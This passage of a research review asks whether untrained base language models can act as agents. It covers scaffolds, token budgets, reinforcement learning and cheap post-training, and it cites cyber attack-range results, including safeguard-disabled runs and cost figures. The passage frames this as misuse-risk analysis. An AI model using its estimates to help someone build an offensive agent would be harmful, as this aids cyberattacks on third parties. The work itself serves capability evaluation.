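C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures.

Interaction depth matters because some problems take more than one round. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent has to guess the rest or know it already, however many attempts it gets.

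The model attempted three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. The first set was competition mathematics with no tool. The second required two searches that the model could do in either order, such as looking up two people to compare them. The third required two searches, the second of which depended on the result of the first, as in the film example. On the search problems, the model could make up to five searches per attempt. Each search covered only ten paragraphs, two of which contained the information it needed.

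The researchers then trained two copies of the model on the same 200 practice questions, none of them mathematical. They trained one copy with outcome-based reinforcement learning and the other to imitate correct worked examples. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once.

| Problems | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
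| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On dependent searches, the starting model did slightly better on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The version trained with reinforcement learning overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to solve problems it could not solve before.

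The evidence for that is a handful of problems. Reinforcement learning gained five dependent-search problems and lost one. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, three problems were gained and three lost, so the total number of changes was the same. Sixty-four failed attempts also can't establish that a model is unable to solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail all 64 more than half the time.

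The researchers found that training mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and that neither the trained nor the untrained version benefited from more than two searches. The improvement seemed to come from better use of the search results. If the untrained model already had these strategies, it might eventually have found the missing answers with more attempts.

Imitation did noticeably worse than reinforcement learning on dependent searches. Nine problems were solved only by the model trained with reinforcement learning and one only by the model trained by imitation. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation-trained model had become repetitive, trying about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a problem, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. An operator who trains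 a model on a few examples may therefore lose some of the variety that makes retries worthwhile.

These results are hard to apply to true base models, mainly because the experiment's "base" model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained to follow instructions. It was "base" only in that it had not yet been trained as an agent. The experiment does suggest that such a model, given enough attempts and a way to recognise the right answer, can solve nearly as many short search problems as one trained as an agent. A true base model would probably need more attempts, and might never solve some of the problems.

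### Training helps most after a mistake

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used the same measure on a wider range of tasks. In one, the agent wrote a program, saw which tests the program failed and revised it. The others involved calling software tools, querying a database and crossing a grid in a game called FrozenLake. The trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. They also stayed ahead on Terminal-Bench, a set of more realistic command-line tasks. These results are considerably stronger evidence that training extends what an agent can do than results from six search problems could be.

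But the advantage disappeared when the agents had few turns. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B succeeded at least once in eight attempts, before and after a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Job (full number of turns) | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
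| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| Tool calls (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the model in identical situations, half of them taken from each version's runs, and sampled 16 next actions from both. They scored programming actions by the share of tests the new code passed, and FrozenLake moves by an exact calculation of how good each move was. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones, and its average action was no better than the starting model's. During training on the programming jobs, the reward for finishing rose while the quality of single steps fell.

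The trained model recovered from setbacks better than the starting model. To test this, the researchers made a random move in FrozenLake that took the agent further from its goal, and in programming they had a smaller model damage the code so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time in both. When the agents carried on to the end, the trained model finished 38.5% of the programming jobs, against 22.9% for the starting model, and 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, against 38.6%.

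Zhu and colleagues call their planted errors proxies, and these may differ from the errors agents make themselves. The researchers also collected 191 real runs in which an agent had just made a faulty tool call, about half from each version of the model. The trained model corrected the call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. This test is smaller than the others, but its result agrees with theirs.

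On Terminal-Bench, the starting model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over a complete successful run, these small differences added up, and the trained model gave the text of its runs a vastly higher probability than the starting model did. This helps explain how training can make an agent more successful without making each step better. It doesn't prove that the starting model would fail, since it might complete the task in a different way.

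These starting models don't appear to have been true base models either. Zhu and colleagues call Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models, but those names belong to the post-trained releases, and the names of the base versions end in "Base". The prompt also gives the model direct instructions and a count of its remaining turns, and the general template has no worked examples. That would be an odd way to prompt a base model. The two other starting models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, and InternVL3.5-8B, another post-trained model.

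In the experiment, models with plenty of post-training still recovered poorly until they were trained as agents. Base models can reasonably be expected to recover at least as badly, because most published text records finished work and leaves out the failed attempts. Results from PaLM, a true base model, give some support. Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of its failures on the Wikipedia questions to searches that returned nothing useful, after which it had trouble finding another way to the answer. These failures were separate from the runs in which it repeated itself. The link is still an inference, because nobody in these studies compared recovery in a base model and its trained version.

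### Restarting the run or resetting the step

If recovery is the main thing that base models lack, an operator should care a great deal about when the software steps in. In the earlier 20-step example, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time got through 12% of its runs without a mistake. That calculation counted the other 88% as failures, but some of them may still succeed if the agent can recover:

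chance of success = chance of a clean run + chance of a mistake × chance of finishing after one

The programming results can substitute for the last number, although they come from a different kind of task and from models that are better trained than a pure base model.

| Chance of finishing after a mistake | Runs that succeed | Runs for a 95% chance | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never recovers) | 12% | 24 | 480 |
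| 22.9% (starting model) | 32% | 8 | 160 |
| 38.5% (trained model) | 46% | 5 | 100 |

With a perfect check and undo at each step, all three agents need only about 22 calls, because none of them has to continue from a mistake. An agent's ability to recover therefore matters a lot when the operator sees only the finished result, but hardly at all when the operator can reset each bad step. Similarly, restarting the whole game sent the repetitive Gemma agent back to the same fridge, but a program that rejected the useless command and asked for a different one might have got it moving.

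Where the software can't undo a step, an agent that can repair the damage has an advantage, and agent training would make a bigger difference. But recovery can't help if a single mistake ends the run, and in these experiments standard reinforcement learning didn't make individual steps more reliable. Zhu and colleagues warn about tasks with irreversible actions, such as financial transactions.

This weakness seems fairly easy to fix, at least partly. When the researchers varied the number of turns during training, so that the model sometimes had to succeed quickly, its individual steps improved. With a quarter of the turns, it succeeded on 38.1% of the programming jobs, compared with 29.2% after standard training, and it did no worse with all the turns. Training can therefore teach a model to avoid mistakes, even if the usual method doesn't.

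### Base models that have already seen agents at work

PaLM had to learn the tool loop from one or two examples in its prompt. Newer models may have already seen thousands of such examples, because developers have begun to include them in pretraining data. These models still count as base models, as Olmo-3-7B does.

Yandex, for example, trained its AliceAI model on 17.5 trillion tokens of general material, extended the length of text it could handle, and then added a final stage of 280 billion tokens, about 1.5% of the training, devoted to reasoning and tool use. The final stage raised the share of AIME 2026 problems the model solved within 32 attempts from 33.3% to 96.7%, and the share of problems it solved within eight attempts on a set of difficult programming contests from 23.3% to 68.9%. Yandex released the resulting model under the name "Base".

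The base model in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* solved none of the AIME 2026 problems in 128 attempts. Another base model with better preparation was not held back by this possible limit, so judging base models in general from the first result would have been a serious mistake.

Yandex found that worked reasoning wasn't enough to make a good agent. Adding records of tool use during pretraining made the model a better agent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Yandex's report doesn't show how well the released model would work in a tool loop without that later training. It mentions that base models often make formatting errors even on contest problems, so some of their earlier unreliability evidently remains.

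Records of agents at work take a lot of work to produce, since somebody has to set up the environment, run the agent and check the result. In *SPT*, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) tried material that is easier to obtain, the "skills" that people write and publish for AI agents. A skill is a set of instructions for a certain kind of job, often with scripts, templates and reference files. The researchers collected 38,040 skills and continued pretraining three base models on them. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same amount of general text or of agent records. They then fine-tuned every copy in the same way and tested it on four sets of questions about tools and agent work, including APTBench.

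| Base model | No extra pretraining | General text | Agent records | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo, 1.6 billion parameters | 13.9 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 25.4 |
| Instella, 3 billion | 21.4 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 28.5 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 53.5 |

These are average scores after fine-tuning on examples of tool calls. Models trained on skills scored higher at every size, both here and after a more general kind of fine-tuning. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Mixing skills with general text raised scores further. After the general fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 38.6 with a mixture that was 30% skills, compared with 22.1 with skills alone and 15.6 with general text alone. Unlike the comparison between Qwen3 and SmolLM3, this experiment kept the model fixed and varied only the data, so it's much better evidence that pretraining text affects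 how good an agent a model can become.

Skills are also spreading quickly. Sun and colleagues counted 170,226 on npm, a public software registry, in February 2026 and 1,640,440 in June. A developer who gathers pretraining text from public sources may well collect many of them without setting out to build an agent. Results from PaLM or Llama-2 could then understate what a current base model can do in a tool loop, and operators will be less and less able to infer from the label "base" how much a model knows about agent work.

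A model without agent training could know how to do a job and still fail to recover from its first mistake. A skill describes how the work should go, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure error recovery separately or test long interactive jobs.

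## Measurements of what scaffolds, larger budgets and newer models add

Herd expected dramatic gains from better scaffolds, and Ruthenis saw almost none. Researchers can test this by changing only the software around a model. They can also vary the budget, the number of tokens an agent may use before the software stops it, or switch to a newer model while keeping the software and budget fixed.

So far, newer models have brought the largest gains. A bad scaffold can halve a model's performance, but a very good one seems to do only a little better than a simple, well-made loop. Larger budgets help, mostly with recent models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from post-trained models, and the one direct measurement of a base model as an agent was poor.

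### How an elicitation study works

The researchers split their tasks into a development set and a test set. They try out prompts, tools and other changes on the development tasks, fix what goes wrong, and then run the finished agent on the test tasks, which they haven't used before. Without this separation, a prompt that happened to suit a few tasks would look like a general improvement. The gain from elicitation is the improved agent's score on the test tasks minus the plain agent's.

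METR has published guidelines for such studies that sort an agent's failures by how easy they are to fix. A failure is "spurious" if a small amount of training or a simple software change would fix it on almost any task. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. Tradeoffs, where a fix for one task causes problems on another, fall in between. For example, an agent that checks every step very carefully may run out of budget. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix spurious failures, even during the final test, or count those runs as successes, and should leave real failures alone.

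Many of a base model's faults would count as spurious, including broken formats, invented tools and repetitive habits. But METR lists forgetting the goal and struggling to use earlier information as real failures. If that's right, an operator could quickly fix the faults that look worst and still have an agent that can't finish a long job. METR described these categories as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether failures divide this way.

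The guidelines also say to give a model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools before testing it, because anyone who steals or downloads the model could do the same. This is sensible for measuring risk, but it's another reason so few people have tested base models as agents without such training.

### Gains expressed as training compute

It is hard to compare a technique that adds ten points on a mathematics test with one that adds ten points on a trivia test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to solve this by asking how much more training would have produced the same improvement. They calculated it like this:

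1. Take a model that developers trained with an amount of computation C, and note its score on a benchmark.
2. Note the model's higher score with the enhancement, such as a new tool or a better prompt.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published scores rather than running their own experiments, so they could often give only a minimum for the gain. For example, other researchers had fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

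| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
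| An agent that searches over possible solutions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times higher |
| A verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some of the comparisons involve true base models such as GPT-3, so these results apply to base models more directly than most later work does.

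These gains don't show that anybody can turn a base model into a good agent this cheaply. More pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator only improves its arithmetic, so a gain of 20 on one benchmark is worth much less than 20 times the training. InstructGPT is an extreme case, with an enormous gain at following instructions and none on many other tests. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because nobody knows how well the techniques combine. The benchmarks mostly required single answers, and even the agent in the table only wrote short programs. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have much confidence in any individual estimate, but think the estimates are informative taken together.

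### Post-training against better scaffolds

In 2024, METR published a study of the same question using 195 real agent tasks, including repairing servers, building small websites and researching difficult questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the scores had levelled off.

METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in one simple scaffold. The earliest was gpt-4-base, which had no post-training and whose prompt included a demonstration of an agent at work. METR then used the June 2023 release throughout and improved the scaffold with more tools and better prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one.

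| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-base, simple scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), simple scaffold | 30% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), best scaffold | 38% |

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's work on the scaffold added 8 points. The two scores used to calculate that 8-point gain each have a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the model has had competent training for this kind of work.

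The gpt-4-base score is some of the best evidence available that unreliability limits what base models can do. The model was one of the strongest base models of its time, and it completed about one in twenty of METR's tasks. PaLM, a weaker model, did much better in the text game of household chores, but its prompt contained worked examples of the same kind of chore, while METR's tasks came from 12 quite different families.

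A determined operator would probably do better than 5%. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and says that better results are likely possible. It also never tried the base model in METR's best scaffold. Choosing from eight proposed actions might help a base model more than it helped the finished GPT-4, because more of the base model's proposals would be obviously useless.

METR also tested Auto-GPT and a LangChain version of the ReAct loop. With the same model, both did noticeably worse than METR's own scaffold, a short program with two tools. This weakens Ruthenis's argument from the failure of Auto-GPT, because Auto-GPT was apparently a worse test of GPT-4 than METR's scaffold.

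### When the scaffold makes a big difference

Later comparisons have found much larger effects. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model had three attempts at every question with each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the plain tool loop.
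- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model takes turns at planning the work, doing it and reviewing it.
- Planner-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffolds. It excludes runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

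| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions. But on the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of them, depended on its scaffold the most, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater.

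That 28-point gap probably overstates how much the structure of the loop contributed. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two agents had a search tool and a text editor. Opus improved by almost the same amount with either of those two, although they work quite differently, so the tools may explain much of the improvement. The gap also falls to 14 points if the faulty runs count as wrong answers. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a scaffold that forces the model to plan look more useful than it normally would be.

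Zhu and colleagues found that models without agent training are weak at recovering from errors. In Starace's tests on the harder questions, agents that ran into a tool error still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 51% with planner-executor and 57% with planner-actor-rater. Software may therefore be able to supply some of the recovery that a model lacks, although Starace couldn't establish why the rates differed. But planner-executor doesn't work well for every model, as Haiku got only 22.6% of the easier questions right with it, far below its best result.

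Results on software repair are similar. *SWE-bench* is a collection of real software faults with tests that check the fixes. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), scores on its leaderboard typically spanned 15.6 points among entries that used the same model with different scaffolds, and 12.0 points among entries that used the same scaffold with different models. But the entries came from different teams, which put in different amounts of work. One team submitted the same model and scaffold three times, and the number of faults fixed rose from 198 to 277 to 314 out of 500, presumably because the team kept improving the scaffold.

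*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites even larger gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold designed for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score on simulated customer-service jobs by up to 26.7 points, but that is a difference of four jobs out of only 15.

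These figures don't really contradict METR's gain of 8 points, because most of them compare a good scaffold with one that is poor or unsuited to the task, whereas METR started from a loop that already worked reasonably well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the commercial scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. With Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither seemed to outperform METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a very simple loop.

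*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also found that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict its success. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores on software repairs ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. For software work, a simple scaffold with well-chosen tools seems to provide most of the improvement that scaffolding can offer. This makes scaffolding a weak barrier to misuse, because good simple scaffolds are free to download. It also means that a clever new scaffold is unlikely to make a weak model much more capable.

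People on LessWrong still disagree about how much more can be gotten out of existing models. Some argue that companies move on to the next model before anyone has found out what the current one can do, so in three years people will get far more out of today's models. Others reply that the models fail mostly because they don't understand the problem, and that METR's months of work gained less than waiting half a year for a better model would have. In *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 exchange on the forum, one user suggested that METR was underrating OpenAI's models by not running them in Codex. Someone replied that METR had tried this and found no significant difference.

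That is a good answer for programming tasks with a clear score, but it's less convincing for messy jobs, such as running a small business, where developers have done much less training and tuning. Some of the people who doubt that much is left to gain make an exception for these jobs. Some misuse would also involve messy jobs, so better scaffolds may still add more there than the benchmarks suggest.

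*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. An operator who needs only one task done could therefore benefit from trying several scaffolds, even if none is better overall.

### What a larger budget buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done the most detailed work on budgets. Much of it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must complete a long series of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a company network with 32 steps, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

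Raising a token limit takes no special skill and costs fairly little. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Even so, the gains get steadily more expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, used shorter tasks and budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Success rates roughly followed this pattern, where a and b depend on the model and the tasks:

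success rate ≈ a + b × log(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the highest limit cost around $10.

Older models gained less from the extra tokens than models released in November 2025. AISI says that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of where they were, failed to recover from mistakes and couldn't plan far ahead. Base-model agents have the same problems, so they would probably also gain little from a longer run.

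They might gain more if the operator spent the same tokens on many short runs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Irregular suggests comparing such options by cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With the smaller budget, one attempt in twenty works, so each success would take at most 40 million tokens. With the larger budget, each success would take at least 117 million tokens if the failed runs used up their budgets. Short runs would use about a third as many tokens per success in this example, as long as the operator can recognise a success. But they could not complete a task that takes the model 10 million tokens to finish, however many times the operator tried.

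In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended AISI's work to software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with budgets of up to 30 million tokens per run. They also calculated what would happen if an operator split the largest budget into ten shorter runs and needed only one to succeed.

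| Benchmark | Points gained by going from the usual budget to the largest | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

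The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

On all five benchmarks, splitting the budget helped older models more than newer ones. On the FrontierMath problems, some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, because they could make good use of the extra length. The trend suggests that a base model would do best with many short runs, but this is a long extrapolation, since even the oldest model compared had far more post-training than a base model.

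These scores also depend on being able to recognise a right answer. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers in a run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they were not. On the software repairs, the gains were 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it.

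In the runs without feedback, models seldom ran out of tokens. On every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, more than 90% of these runs ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row, so a larger token budget would not have helped them.

The long runs also relied on the model to summarise its own history whenever the text exceeded 130,000 tokens, since no model in the study could hold millions of tokens at once. A base model would be poorly suited to this. If its summary left out the goal or drifted into another kind of document, the rest of the run would go wrong.

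### How quickly newer models improve

On AISI's 32-step network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose nearly sixfold in 18 months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o (released in August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Even the largest improvement AISI measured from a tenfold increase in tokens would have left GPT-4o's average below three steps.

Later models soon finished the whole network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

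AISI also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a similar trend in ordinary software work, where the best models completed less than 5% of hour-long tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% in 2025.

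Newer models also gain more from larger budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks the best models could do reliably from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend across models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more consistently, though savings in tokens were more uneven. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

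The most recent result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, which describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation of models, failed it in every attempt. Both newer models solved it in every completed run, with GPT-6.2 Astra succeeding 12 times out of 12, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave the same way.

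AISI's ranges are easier than many real targets, since the older ones have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent there can keep going after clumsy mistakes that might end a real attempt.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026 that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. NIST, the US standards agency, later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on the 32-step network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the network once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

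All of these models are post-trained. Anyone who finds a base model too unreliable could download one of them instead, so on cyber tasks the relevant delay may be the few months that open models lag behind closed ones.

### Which gains would carry over to a base model

The improvement across generations is the hardest to interpret, because each new release combines more pretraining with more post-training. METR's 2024 study is the only one here that separates the two, and it found that GPT-4 had almost none of its eventual success as an agent before post-training. A newer base model surely encodes more knowledge than an older one, and may have been trained on many records of agents at work. But the rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps was measured on post-trained models, and nobody has shown that their base models improved at a similar rate.

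AISI's results for Mythos Preview are a further reason for caution. An earlier version of the model completed only one of AISI's two original ranges, while a later version completed both. AISI doesn't say what changed between the versions, but further post-training is an obvious possibility.

Some of the gains from larger budgets would carry over to base models. Many short attempts should help wherever a verifier can pick out the good ones, as they did with mathematics problems. Single runs of tens of millions of tokens probably wouldn't help, because they depend on the abilities that AISI found lacking in older models.

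The simplest parts of a scaffold would probably help a base model more than they help the models in these studies. Stopping the model before it invents a tool result, rejecting badly formatted commands and supplying closely matched examples all address faults that post-training has already reduced in the studied models. Planner and rater roles would be harder to transfer because they work by giving the model instructions, so an operator would have to rewrite each role as a document for the base model to continue. Haiku's weak results with planner-executor also suggest that a bad plan can be worse than having no plan.

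The published comparisons don't show how much each part contributes. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used public leaderboard data to estimate what scaffolds contribute, but found the data too coarse to separate one component from another. The most useful missing experiment would test a current base model in a well-built scaffold, with matched examples and a program that chooses among several proposed actions at each step. If the model still completed only 5% of tasks, that would be fairly strong evidence that unreliability limits misuse of untrained base models. METR's 5% came from a simple loop and a day or two of work on the prompt, which is less effort than a motivated misuser might plausibly make.

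## How cheaply a base model can be trained into an agent

An operator who works only with prompts, software and retries cannot change the base model itself, but someone who has its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can train it further. The model's unreliability protects people only as long as everyone with the weights is unable or unwilling to do so.

METR found that OpenAI's own post-training accounted for most of GPT-4's success as an agent. But OpenAI has expert staff and a lot of hardware, so this doesn't show that a small group could do the same. More recent evidence suggests that some of the improvement is very cheap to get, especially the ability to write correct tool calls. It is much less clear how cheaply anyone can train a base model to complete a long task.

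### Ten hours on one chip

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the training. Each agent received a very small base model, a test to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. It got no starter code or training data, and the rules forbade training on the test's own questions or handing in a different model. The study used seven tests and the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

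In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. Before this training, the model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent started training it on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time partway through, and tried again with 20,000. That raised the score to 28.7%, and a last round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent, plus up to about $30 to rent the chip.

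Rank and colleagues found that the base models averaged 7.5% in a chat layout, mostly without worked examples, and 18.1% with a few worked examples and no chat layout. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%.

Agents have improved since. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) describes a system built on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI tested on cyber tasks. The system picks training methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the process at a time, so the effect of each change is clear. The system reached 39.0%.

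| Test | Untrained, chat layout | Untrained, worked examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Trained by *TrainExplorer* | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Short programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
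| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' post-training made less difference.

Except on function calling, Opus 4.6's training improved the models almost no more than a few worked examples in the prompt would have. On four of the other six tests, its trained models did worse than untrained models given examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. The untrained models scored 8.5% on the science test, where guessing would get 25%, which shows how much they were losing to bad formatting.

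Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, also found that early gains usually came from fixing the format. In one common failure, the trained model never stopped writing because the agent had left the end-of-text settings unchanged. The results from *TrainExplorer* are harder to attribute to formatting. Its models scored 78.5% on grade-school mathematics, against 45.0% for the untrained models given examples.

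### What the function-calling result means

In the function-calling test, the model gets a request and a description of a function, and must write a correct call with exactly the right values. Worked examples in the prompt barely helped the untrained models, but ten hours of training raised their scores most of the way to those of the developers' versions, and sometimes higher. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the version that Hugging Face had post-trained to use tools.

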